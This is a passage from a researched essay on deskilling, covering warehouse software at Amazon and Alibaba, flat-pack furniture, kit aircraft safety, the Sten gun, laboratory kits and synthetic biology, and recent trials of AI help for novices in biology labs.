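This redesign was slow and expensive. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made the robots, in 2012 and had its first robotic warehouse running by 2014. Kiva's original picking program handled one order at a time, which suited other companies' warehouses better than Amazon's. A new program has run in all of Amazon's robotic warehouses in North America, more than 50 of them, since 2017. Allgor and colleagues, who work for Amazon, report that it cut the distance robots travel per item by 62% and the number of robots needed by 31%,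 saving half a billion dollars by 2020. These figures don't measure how much skill the workers need.

People still deal with the exceptions. When an item falls off a shelf onto the robots' floor, Amazon sends in a worker wearing a vest that makes nearby robots stop.

### Two days of training and eight months of work

HR Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon trained seasonal workers in two days, often starting them on the warehouse floor with instructions on a screen. The screen showed packers how to pack each item and which container to use. New workers probably took longer than two days to reach full speed. At the time, Amazon hired about 120,000 people for the holidays. It planned to hire 250,000 for the 2025 season, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon plans 250,000 U.S. holiday hires*.

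Short training matters because workers leave quickly. The New York Times found that before the pandemic Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers every week, or roughly 150% a year, almost double the rate in retail and logistics. At that rate the average worker stays about 33 weeks. Two days of training take up just over 1% of that time, whereas six weeks would take up nearly a fifth. Like Ford in 1913, Amazon could keep operating with very high turnover because the jobs were easy to learn.

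Making a job easy to learn does not guarantee that a firm can find enough workers. Fortune (2022) describes a leaked Amazon report which warned that the company could run out of people to hire. Raising warehouse productivity by 25% through automation would only slightly delay the problem. A former manager in Phoenix said that the company had become so worried about losing people that it was "almost impossible to get fired". Software can measure a worker's pace to the second, but the threat of being fired for working too slowly depends on whether the firm can find a replacement.

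### When packers choose a bigger box

Packing needs more judgment than picking, because several objects have to fit into one box. Alibaba's software tells packers which box to use and in what order to put the items in, with the aim of leaving as little empty space as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box.

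The study separates two reasons why packers deviate from the software's solution. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the software does not and has a better solution. For example, the database might list the wrong size for an item, or a soft item might squash into a smaller space than its dimensions suggest. In a "complexity deviation", the software's solution would work, but the packer cannot or does not want to follow it exactly. A packer who tries a tight arrangement, gives up and fetches a larger box has wasted the time spent on the first box. Overall, the deviations made packing slower.

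The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make packers more obedient. For two weeks in 2018, they tested the new program on 782,360 packages and 757 workers, randomly assigning each order to the new program or the old one. Among the packages the model had targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

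This is strong evidence because the trial was large, randomized and part of ordinary work. But the 4.5% applies only to the targeted packages, so the average saving over all packages was smaller. About four-fifths of the switches remained. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

The old program gave packers exact instructions that were often correct in theory, but some packers could not make the items fit. The new program made the task easier by leaving more of the box empty, instead of giving clearer instructions. A clearer picture of the tight arrangement might also have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

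### When managers override the staffing plan

Amazon has used software to direct its managers as well. In the spring of 2019, according to BloombergQuint, executives told the managers of one warehouse to follow a program called AutoFlow, which revised its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. An early version had recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another. Managers could overrule the program if something went wrong, but Amazon mostly wanted them to let it fail so its developers could learn from the failures. The head of the shipping department said his team did better than the software.

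Newer tools have met the same resistance. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers who repeatedly overrode an AI staffing system, as Business Insider had reported. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* gives some of their reasons. The system recommended cuts after a brief dip in packages, or moved people away from urgent work. One manager asked whether the system knew that a tall, heavy man would do a certain job better than a small 67-year-old woman.

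If the managers were right about such things, their overrides were information deviations, and they helped. But managers also resisted when the software would have left their own area short of people. Those overrides could help one department at the expense of the whole building. Amazon would have to compare similar shifts with and without overrides to find out which effect was larger.

Amazon has responded differently from Alibaba, and one of its planning documents called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". The company has a financial reason to want compliance. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes. Internal documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year. Amazon says those figures are inaccurate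 and come from hypothetical models, and that managers remain in charge.

### Orders from a device or from a manager

Workers may also respond to who seems to be giving the orders. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (2022), Bai, Dai and colleagues tested this on 50 pickers in a warehouse in Alibaba's network. The workers were paid by the hour and collected about 20 items per list. For two weeks in 2019, half received each list from a manager, while the others scanned a barcode to get theirs. An algorithm had set both groups' lists, which were equally difficult.

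According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the pickers who scanned a barcode were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workload, time of day and the workers' characteristics. These pickers also considered the process fairer, and the gain was largest among those who cared most about fairness. A second field experiment gave similar results.

The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change. Although the researchers collected nearly 4,500 lists, each group had only 25 people, so a few unusually fast or slow people could have affected the average. Both arrangements were also new, since pickers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. The gap could therefore mean that people disliked getting their lists from a manager, rather than that the device made them work harder. The experiment tested how people see an algorithm,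 not whether it assigns work well.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm. Enforcement cases vary more than items on a pick list, so a manager's knowledge of the cases and the staff probably matters more than in a warehouse. Suggesting a completion date for a case raised the share finished on time by about four points, so a simple instruction helped although automatic assignment did not.

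### Injuries and the pace of work

Warehouse work is easy to learn but hard on the body. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 4.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in American warehousing and storage in 2025, down from 4.6 in 2024 but still twice the 2.2 for all private industry.

Amazon and its critics describe its safety record very differently. The company says that the rate of injuries needing more than first aid in its American warehouses fell 16% in 2025 and 39% over six years. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 79% over the same six years but did not improve in 2025. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, concluded in *Failure To Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's rate of serious warehouse injuries in 2024 was about twice the industry's.

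Both could be right, because a rate can fall a long way and still be high. Amazon's lost-time rate also leaves out injuries when the employer moves the worker to lighter duties, because the worker loses no time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts such cases separately. Private industry had 558,300 of them in 2025, compared with 842,500 cases that involved days away from work.

#### Robots and repetition

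Robots seem to have replaced some severe injuries with minor ones. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, summarizes a study in the journal *ILR Review* that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries. Those percentages mean more injuries overall in the robotic warehouses, unless at least about two-thirds of injuries in the traditional ones were severe. In Reddit posts that the researchers also analyzed, Amazon workers described robotic warehouses as less physically tiring but more mentally draining, because the work was faster and more repetitive.

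The likely reason is that robots removed the walking. A picker who walks between shelves gets a break from reaching, while one who stands at a station repeats the same few movements all day. Strains and similar injuries account for more than half of those Amazon records. Amazon has also tried to redesign this part of the job. ABC News' *As Amazon expands use of warehouse robots* describes a storage system that presents containers to workers so they do not have to stretch or squat.

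#### The dispute over speed targets

The most detailed official inquiry is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders. It drew on an internal Amazon study called Project Soteria. During the pandemic, Amazon had temporarily given workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who worked too slowly. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, the study found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and recommended making them permanent. Company leaders refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity.

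Amazon called the report a false narrative, arguing that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as the company became faster. This rebuttal is weak because Amazon also changed its equipment, training and layouts during those years, which could have reduced injuries even if the speed targets were causing some. Project Soteria examined the targets more directly, though the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses at the same time.

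Regulators have had mixed success. Amazon reports that in a settlement the federal safety agency, OSHA, withdrew all but one of its citations over physical strain, and that a judge in Washington state dismissed similar claims. In New York, union members recently secured a state investigation of their warehouse, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*.

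North Bay Business Journal's *Inside an Amazon warehouse, robots' ways rub off on humans* describes a reporter's visit to Amazon's Staten Island warehouse in 2019, which lasted a few hours and was chaperoned by the company. The reporter found the warehouse more humane than a fired worker had claimed, but concluded that both sides had a point.

### What workers bring to the job

Once a task is this simple, a machine may be able to do it. According to Fortune (2025), Amazon's Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, can do much of the work of picking and stowing, two of the company's most common jobs. EMARKETER reports that robots cut staffing needs by 25% at a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, and that Amazon plans to copy the design at about 40 more sites by 2027.

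For now, the company still relies on people to recognize an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else, which almost every adult can do without training. The software tells them which object to move and where, and a barcode scan shows whether they got it right. Warehouses therefore show that software can direct very large numbers of people through tasks that others have already made simple. They provide little evidence about skilled manual work. A welder needs control of the hand as well as instructions, and a barcode scan cannot show whether a weld is sound. Even in the warehouse, when packers struggled to fit items into a tight box, Alibaba got better results by letting them use a bigger one.

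## Products designed for untrained builders: furniture, aircraft and simple wartime guns

Alibaba could change the box but not the objects inside, whereas a manufacturer can redesign the objects so that an untrained person can assemble them. The designer and the parts factory do most of the skilled work before the builder opens the box.

### How design makes assembly easier

A flat-pack bookcase uses most of the common methods, including keeping the number of part types low. Suppose the bookcase has eight holes, four for long screws and four for short ones. Someone who puts the screws in at random has a one-in-70 chance of getting all eight right. If the designer makes all the screws the same length, the builder can't mix them up.

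The factory also drills the holes, so the buyer does not have to mark them out as the machinist did on the steel plate. Each hole shows where a screw goes and holds it there.

A rectangular side panel can go into the same space in four ways: as drawn, upside down, inside out, or both. The designer can place the holes symmetrically, so that all four are correct, or unevenly, so that only one fits. The worst panel fits all four ways but works in only one, because the builder may not discover the mistake until ten steps later, when the hinge holes turn out to face the wall.

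Generous tolerances let parts go together without filing. Suppose one panel has two pegs that fit into two holes in another, and the spacing of each pair may be off by up to 0.2 mm. The spacings can then differ by as much as 0.4 mm, so each hole has to be at least 0.4 mm wider than its peg. That gap lets a novice push the panels together easily, but they wobble until another fitting pulls the joint tight.

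The manufacturer can supply the difficult parts ready-made. People who assemble their own furniture do not make the hinges, and few people who build aircraft at home make the engines.

### What makes a furniture kit difficult

Psychologists have tried to measure which features make a product hard to assemble. In *Identifying the task variables that predict object assembly difficulty*, Jones, Richardson and Torrance (2006) looked for physical attributes that would let a designer predict the difficulty. According to Medical Xpress (2010), Miles Richardson, of the University of Derby, identified four characteristics common to all self-assembly products and then timed adults as they built furniture kits. The results gave a formula for telling easy kits from hard ones.

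The same features seem to matter whatever the builder's age. Richardson, Jones and colleagues, in *Identifying the task characteristics that predict children's construction task performance*, found that the model based on adults also predicted how well children aged 7–8 and 10–11 did. Richardson, Hunt and Richardson (2014), in *Children's Construction Task Performance and Spatial Ability*, then had 96 children, in three groups aged from 7 to 14, build seven set objects. Four things predicted the difficulty:

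- how symmetrical the parts were
- how many different kinds of part there were
- how many parts the object used
- how many parts the child had to choose from

A formula of this kind adds a separate amount of time for each feature. Suppose each part adds 20 seconds to the job and each type of part adds another 40. A designer who reduced a kit from 30 parts of ten types to 20 parts of four types would save 200 seconds by using fewer parts and 240 by using fewer types, or more than seven minutes in all. The designer could work this out from the drawings before anyone made a part.

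The fourth feature suggests a cheap improvement that changes neither the product nor the tools that make it. If the maker packs 60 parts in six numbered bags of ten, one for each stage, the builder has only ten parts to choose from at a time. Sorting the parts in advance also saved time in the LEGO demonstration described earlier.

A formula that predicts difficulty does not show that a new design works. Kits with many parts may also be larger or have a less obvious structure, so removing parts might save less time than the formula implies. The furniture study also measured time, which is an incomplete guide to mistakes because someone can fit a shelf upside down quickly. To find out how often buyers make mistakes, a manufacturer would have to give different people the old and new versions of the same product and count the errors.

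### Kit aircraft and the 51-percent rule

Amateur aircraft builders had to do much more themselves before companies began selling kits of factory-made parts in the 1970s. The US government created a category for amateur-built aircraft in 1952, and most early builders worked from their own designs or from plans they shared. By 2011 the United States had nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft, and most new ones were built from kits, according to *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board.

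American rules limit how much of the work a kit manufacturer can do for the builder. To register an aircraft as amateur-built, the builder must have done more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks. If the factory has done 40% of them, paid helpers must do less than 10%. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a list of kits that leave enough work to the amateur, but it does not assess whether a kit makes an airworthy aircraft.

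Because the rule counts tasks rather than hours, makers can still save builders a lot of time. Van's Aircraft sells some models as both standard and "quick-build" kits; in the quick-build kits, the factory has assembled more of the structure. The company claims this cuts building time by 35–40%, and the FAA accepts both versions of its two-seat RV-7.

The Experimental Aircraft Association, an organization for people who build and fly such aircraft, surveyed builders and owners in 2011. The median builder had taken four years and 2,000 hours, or about ten hours a week. If the claim by Van's held for a project of that size, a quick-build kit would save 700 to 800 hours, and someone working at the same pace would finish in about two and a half years.

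The NTSB's charts of the survey also allow a comparison between kits and plans:

| Completed aircraft | From a kit | From plans |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 hours | 21% | 14% |
| Under 2,000 hours | 55% | 41% |
| Under 3,000 hours | 84% | 70% |
| Under five years | 74% | 55% |

The difference is smaller than one might expect, given that people who work from plans have to make the parts from raw materials. But the kit aircraft were also more elaborate. Among aircraft finished or under construction, 46% of those from kits had electronic cockpit displays, compared with 16% of those from plans, and 4% of those from kits had a single seat, compared with 25% of those from plans. Some kit builders probably used the time they saved on parts to make a better-equipped aircraft.

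The table covers only people who finished. The number who gave up is unknown because builders do not have to register a project when they start. The FAA advises them to register 60 to 120 days before they expect to finish, so an abandoned project may never appear in its records. The median of 2,000 hours may therefore describe persistent builders better than typical kit buyers.

Many of these builders supplemented the instructions with advice from other builders, kit makers, mechanics or the association's volunteer technical counselors. They were also willing to work unpaid. At $15 an hour, 2,000 hours of labor would cost $30,000, which few commercial manufacturers could ignore. A kit can therefore succeed as a hobby even if paying novices to build it would be expensive.

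### Accidents: building faults and unfamiliar aircraft

Amateur-built aircraft had a poor safety record. Between 2001 and 2010 they had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per flight hour as comparable factory-built aircraft, and about four times as many fatal ones. The NTSB classified each accident by its main event:

| Main event | Amateur-built: all accidents | Comparable: all accidents | Amateur-built: fatal accidents | Comparable: fatal accidents |
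|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 23.1% | 13.7% | 43.9% | 29.7% |
| Engine or propulsion failure | 23.2% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.5% |
| Failure of another system or component | 9.4% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 3.6% |

If the fatal accident rate was four times as high, these shares suggest that loss of control accounted for roughly half of the excess, and failures of engines and other systems for a little over a quarter.

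Some of the mechanical failures clearly came from building mistakes. In April 2011 an RV-10 that had flown for about four hours caught fire over Ohio because of a loose fitting in its fuel line. The pilot put out the fire and landed in a pasture. On another aircraft, a badly placed clamp wore through an oil line. But experts made similar mistakes. One engine that a certified mechanic had overhauled failed because its spark plugs were loose or cross-threaded. In many other cases, investigators could not find out why the engine lost power.

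Few of the accidents involved a structural failure. This is encouraging evidence for redesign, because the structure is the part that kit makers and plan designers work out most fully. Problems were more common in fuel lines, engines and other systems, which varied from one aircraft to the next. Converted car engines powered 15% of the aircraft in the 2011 accidents but accounted for 23% of the engine failures.

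However, aircraft built from kits were not obviously safer than those built from plans. Among aircraft that crashed while their builders still owned them, 80% came from kits and 19% from plans. The shares were almost the same among survey respondents who had finished an aircraft, at 79% and 19%. Kit aircraft may have flown more hours or at higher speeds, so a comparison per hour flown could have a different result.

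Unfamiliarity with the aircraft is the most likely explanation for much of the loss of control. The pilots in these accidents had more flying experience than pilots in accidents with factory-built aircraft (a median of 1,000 hours, compared with 810), but less in the type of aircraft they were flying (61 hours, compared with 152). A 64-year-old student pilot had never flown an aircraft with a tailwheel before he took off in the one he had built. The tail came up sooner than he expected, and he climbed too steeply and lost control.

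Accidents in second-hand aircraft help to separate the risks of building from those of flying, because the buyer has to learn an unfamiliar aircraft that has usually already passed its test flights. In 2011, 10 accidents happened on the first flight of a new amateur-built aircraft and 14 on the first flight after someone bought a used one. Loss of control in flight was the most common event in those 14 accidents. Used aircraft made up 55% of all amateur-built aircraft in accidents that year, but only about 27% of the finished aircraft in the survey. The survey was voluntary and may have attracted more builders than buyers, which would exaggerate the gap.

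A badly balanced or unusual aircraft is harder to fly, so not every loss of control was the pilot's fault. The NTSB recommended that builders test the fuel system and report the results before the FAA certified an aircraft, as Canada already required, and that pilots have better access to training in the type they were about to fly. The fuel system test would catch some building errors regardless of the builder's skill, while the training relied on instruction.

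Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study* describes an intense reaction from homebuilders and confusion about the source of the data. The NTSB had corrected some earlier errors by checking which aircraft in accident records were actually amateur-built, and this lowered the total. The NTSB's figures stop in 2011, so they are better evidence about the causes of accidents than about the current risk of flying a kit aircraft.

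### The Sten and other simple wartime guns

Britain needed weapons within months in 1940, after its army had left most of its equipment at Dunkirk. According to Imperial War Museums, the designers of the Sten submachine gun made ease of manufacture their main concern. They kept the number of parts low and avoided traditional gunmaking methods where they could.

The Gisborne Herald's *British Achievement* (1942) says the Sten's designers started in December 1940 and had a prototype within a month. By the end of January, the gun had passed its official test and the government had ordered 100,000. Papers Past's *The Sten Gun* says British factories had made a million by July 1942. Both wartime newspaper reports probably served as propaganda too, but the museum's later count of at least 2.6 million for the Mark II alone makes roughly that rate of production believable.

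The military historian Chris McNab writes in HistoryNet that the first version of the Sten gun took up to 12 hours to make, which officials considered too long. He puts the Mark II, which followed within months, at five and a half hours and about $10, compared with $70 for the American Thompson gun that Britain had been importing. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Sten (1997.43.2)*, the Sten cost less than a good pair of shoes.

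#### Small workshops and specialized plants

Hundreds of small firms made parts and subassemblies for the Sten, many with no experience of weapons. Some of the work went on in stables, lofts and even hen houses. But Imperial War Museums counts only six contractors for the Mark II. Both accounts could be true if the small workshops sent their parts to a few large plants, as feeder shops did for American aircraft factories. Photographs published with McNab's article show rows of workers assembling and inspecting guns at a government factory near Liverpool.

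Simplifying most of the gun made the barrel and the bolt, which still required precision machining, the bottleneck. Barrels threatened to hold up the whole program until Walter Hackett, a director of a specialized engineering firm in Birmingham, found a faster way to make them. By McNab's account, this avoided delays of up to a year. The official in charge of weapons manufacture later called it the greatest contribution anyone had made to small-arms production during the war.

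The United States did something similar with its M3 submachine gun. The arms writer Iannamico reports that the army gave the work to a General Motors division that already had relevant experience from making car lamps and hubcaps. By June 1944 it was making 1,000 guns a day. The first contract price was $17.92, which understates the cost of the whole gun because it left out the bolt assembly, one of the more demanding parts.

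Even with its simple design, the Sten was not easy to produce without factories. Resistance groups in occupied Poland made about 1,300, but blacksmiths, machinists and other skilled craftsmen built many of them virtually by hand. The deskilling depended on industrial tooling and specialized suppliers as well as on the design.

#### Jams and accidental firing

Soldiers complained that the Sten jammed and could fire by accident if dropped. In November 1942 a single gun wounded four British parachutists during a jump near Tunis. Using unskilled workers did not necessarily cause these faults. McNab and the Pitt Rivers Museum both blame the jamming on the design of the magazine, which a craftsman would also have reproduced. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Sten Gun* says the makers eventually added a safety mechanism to deal with accidental firing.

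Better evidence of poor workmanship comes from the Canadian troops who took the gun on the Dieppe raid in August 1942. According to the encyclopedia, they found before the raid that many parts had to be adjusted and tested for the gun to work properly. Interchangeable parts were supposed to eliminate this fitting, so the factories had saved labor partly by leaving some of the work to the soldiers.

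Even at Dieppe, the gun's design was not the only problem. The army had issued the guns just before the raid, so some still had packing grease in them, and many soldiers had not practiced because ammunition was short. Units later found that training and maintenance made a large difference. Complaints also don't show how often the guns failed, because soldiers had more reason to report a gun that jammed than one that worked.

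Australia developed its own submachine gun, the Owen, which was heavier than the Sten and, according to McNab, rated far superior. A cheap product that novices can make is not always the best a country could have produced, but Britain in 1941 was short of both time and machine tools.

### What stayed with experts, and how many units repaid the design

All three products depended on skilled designers, but they left different parts of the remaining work to experts:

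| Product | Work for people without trade training | Work that experts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-pack furniture | Joining finished panels and fittings | Design, factory tooling, machine set-up |
| Kit aircraft | More than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks | Design, most engines, official inspection, flight training |
| Sten gun | Simple parts and assembly | Design, tooling, precision parts |

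Furniture comes closest to eliminating the need for skill, partly because small assembly errors, such as a crooked shelf, rarely hurt anyone. Many aircraft builders become considerably more skilled over their long projects, so their success is weaker evidence of what a novice could do in an afternoon. The Sten's makers could divide the work among many people, whereas someone building an aircraft at home usually has to learn every operation.

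Reliable figures for the design effort are scarce, but the hours saved per unit show how large it could have been and still saved time overall. The break-even volume described earlier can also be calculated in hours, by dividing the hours of design by the hours saved per unit. The design efforts below are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

| Product | Assumed design effort | Hours saved per unit | Units needed |
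|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture kit, compared with an earlier version | 2,000 hours | One-third | 6,000 |
| Quick-build aircraft, compared with a standard kit | 50,000 hours | 450 | About 110 |
| Sten Mark II, compared with the first version | 100,000 hours | 6.5 | About 15,400 |

The aircraft row assumes that a quick-build kit saves the amateur 750 hours and adds 300 hours of factory work. Each aircraft takes so long to build that the savings make up for even a large design effort after about 110 sales. The Sten would have needed 15,400 guns, which was about a week's output or less at the "tens of thousands each week" that the Gisborne Herald reported. Some of the 6.5 hours saved per gun probably came from practice and better organization rather than the new design. But even if the design accounted for only a tenth of the saving, it would have made up for the effort after 154,000 guns, about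 6% of the Mark II's production.

A furniture maker pays to design an easier kit, but the buyer saves the 20 minutes. The maker recovers the cost only if the easier kit sells better or leads to fewer returns and complaints. A firm might therefore leave a kit harder to assemble than necessary, even when a better design would save its customers far more time than it would take to draw.

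## Laboratory kits: how much skill they removed from biology

Biologists also buy laboratory kits, which are boxes of ready-made solutions, disposable parts and instructions for one procedure, such as purifying DNA. A factory has already done the difficult work. Weiner and Slatko (2008), in *Kits and their unique role in molecular biology*, say the first kits appeared nearly twenty years earlier. They quote Eli Whitney, the musket maker, who wanted to form tools so that "the tools themselves shall fashion the work".

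### What a DNA purification kit does

Purifying DNA means separating it from the proteins and other contents of a cell. Before kits, researchers mixed their own solutions, removed the proteins with hazardous solvents, and drew off the layer of liquid that held the DNA without disturbing the layer next to it. This typically took a few hours, and the method that gave the purest DNA needed a high-speed centrifuge running overnight or longer. A kit usually takes less than an hour. A membrane in a small disposable column holds the DNA while everything else washes through, so researchers don't have to separate the layers by hand.

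| Part of the kit | What the researcher no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Pre-measured solutions | Weigh, mix and adjust chemicals |
| Quality tests at the factory | Find out whether a new batch works |
| Disposable column | Separate layers of liquid by hand and eye |
| Fixed steps and amounts | Adapt a recipe to the job |
| Control sample or color indicator | Guess whether a failure came from the kit or the sample |

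The last row describes error-proofing by warning. In some kits, for example, a dye shows whether the user has mixed the solutions properly.

Training time is harder to compare because laboratories seldom recorded it. Newcomers to the old method had to learn to prepare the solutions, handle the solvents and recognize a good separation, while those using a kit mainly have to learn to use a centrifuge and a pipette, a hand-held tool for measuring small volumes of liquid.

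Kits also make sense for laboratories that process few samples. A laboratory that purifies a dozen samples a week could never pay for the development of a column, but a manufacturer can spread that cost over thousands of laboratories. Suppose a dozen samples take three hours the old way and 40 minutes with a kit that costs $2 more per sample. At $30 an hour, the kit saves $70 of labor for an extra $24, starting with the first batch. The saving is smaller if the researcher can do something else while waiting. If two of the three hours were waiting time, the kit would save only $10 of labor and would be worth the extra $24 only if it also failed less often.

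Kits remove skill only from procedures that many laboratories do in the same way, since an experiment that only one laboratory wants to do has no kit. Ricki Lewis, in *Molecular Biology Reagent Kits Simplify Lab Procedures*, lists a Californian company, BIO 101, that sold separate kits for plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry), whole genomes and RNA.

According to Weiner and Slatko, some biologists resisted kits because they felt that kits deprived researchers of the basic knowledge of how to make reagents. Kits also helped make core facilities possible, where specialists carry out a procedure for a whole institution. As with the drill jig, much of the skill moved to the people who designed and tested the kits.

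### One routine procedure, done many ways

Instruction spread genetic engineering before kits did. A 1982 laboratory manual that biologists nicknamed the "bible" gave recipes clear enough for scientists outside the specialty to follow. Lynch (2002), in *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, describes such protocols as written instructions that specify the ingredients, equipment and order of steps.

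In *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, the sociologists Jordan and Lynch (1992) studied the "plasmid prep", the purification of plasmids from bacteria. Biologists already considered it routine, yet it varied between laboratories and between individuals in the same laboratory. Some people kept to particular steps almost as a ritual, without being sure what the steps achieved. In *Instructed actions in, of and as molecular biology* (1995), Jordan and Lynch rejected the usual assumption that action simply follows from instructions. Someone at the bench has to work out what an instruction means there.

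The variation could mean that each laboratory had skillfully adapted the procedure to its own conditions. It could also mean that most versions of the procedure worked, in which case the rituals were habits rather than skill. Laboratories could have found out by exchanging versions and comparing the results. A kit manufacturer does not need to know the answer, because one version that works almost everywhere is enough.

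*The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique* (Jordan and Lynch, 1998) follows the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies selected stretches of DNA, through the decade after its invention. Its first users moved tubes between baths of different temperatures and added fresh enzyme in every round. A heat-resistant enzyme and a programmable heating machine made both jobs unnecessary. Better instructions could have made the jobs easier to do correctly, but people would still have had to do them.

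### The argument that biology needs less and less skill

Synthetic biology, which emerged in the early 2000s, set out to extend this to the design of living things. Its founders wanted engineers to be able to order standard biological parts from a catalog and assemble them into systems that behave predictably. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes people who expected this to succeed. Markus Schmidt wrote of a "de-skilling" agenda that would open biotechnology to many more people. The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye called the field a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

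Their best evidence is that such changes have already happened to one procedure after another. Biologists came to use kits for purification and machines for PCR, and specialist companies took over other steps entirely. By 2014 a customer without the skill to make a piece of DNA could order it online for about 30 cents per base pair (the unit of DNA length) and receive it by post within days or weeks.

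Even skeptics accept part of this argument. Revill and Jefferson conclude that information and communications technology has contributed to a "partial erosion" of some tacit knowledge. A video can show a hand movement that a written protocol leaves out.

### The argument that kits simplify steps, not projects

Jefferson and colleagues reply that kits and parts affect only some of what biologists know. They use the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into three kinds:

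- Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, and people acquire it only by practice.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have different expertise.

A kit's solutions and leaflet can supply much of the weak tacit knowledge a procedure requires (knowledge that could be written down but often isn't), and a purification column replaces some of the somatic kind (physical skill). A team still has to decide which experiment to do and work out why the last one failed.

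The evidence comes partly from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams build biological systems from standard parts, usually with considerable guidance from senior scientists. One student planned to do both computer modeling and laboratory work but gave up the latter after a few weeks because there was too little time to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two teams saw experiments fail repeatedly, and many standard parts did not work reliably. Amateur biologists had trouble with simpler tasks. Members of a Manchester group built their own PCR machine but found that the hardest part was pipetting samples into a gel. More experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn.

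Kathleen Vogel found similar gaps in professional science. She interviewed the researchers behind a well-known 2002 experiment and learned that one important preparation depended on craft-like techniques that did not appear in the published protocols. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, adds that people have to adapt a protocol to each new site because water, equipment, reagents and local expertise differ. She also argues that teams hold knowledge that no single member has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when they split up.

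Those who expect deskilling can reasonably answer that the iGEM studies date from around 2010 and describe unfinished parts, so judging deskilling by them is like judging interchangeable muskets by the first contracts. A kit also reduces the local differences that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because the manufacturer supplies the same tested solutions to everyone. Her evidence comes from large programs that had to move a whole process between sites, so it is less relevant to a single routine procedure.

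The skeptics can answer that biologists use the time a kit saves to attempt something harder, so a project may need as much skill as before. Participants at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held drew a comparison with aeronautics, arguing that engineers build aircraft from well-understood parts, but that this does not enable any member of the public to build one and run an airline. The comparison does not entirely favor the skeptics, since amateurs do build aircraft from kits, although they need years and a good deal of expert help.

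The two sides would disagree much less if they specified whether they meant a single step or a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting each one right. The chance of finishing without a failure is about 3%. If kits raise the chance of success to 98% for five of the steps, the chance of finishing rises to about 15%. The kits have almost eliminated the skill from half the steps, but most novices still fail. Repeated attempts would improve the odds if the novice can tell which step went wrong.

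### Trials of novices with AI help

Recent experiments test whether instruction from AI can supply the skill that laboratory kits still require. The researchers gave all participants the same equipment and materials and varied only the help they received.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They were given a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. The researchers supplied standard reagents and had already purified the DNA with a commercial column kit.

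Three of the five people with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favor about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had finished. The paper reports three for the group without AI, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. An expert also helped people who got stuck, so neither group relied only on its assigned help.

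The team had first tried a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video. Volunteers found it distracting, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later text version solved that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked on five laboratory tasks for four hours a day over eight weeks, without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AI was blocked for the rest. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

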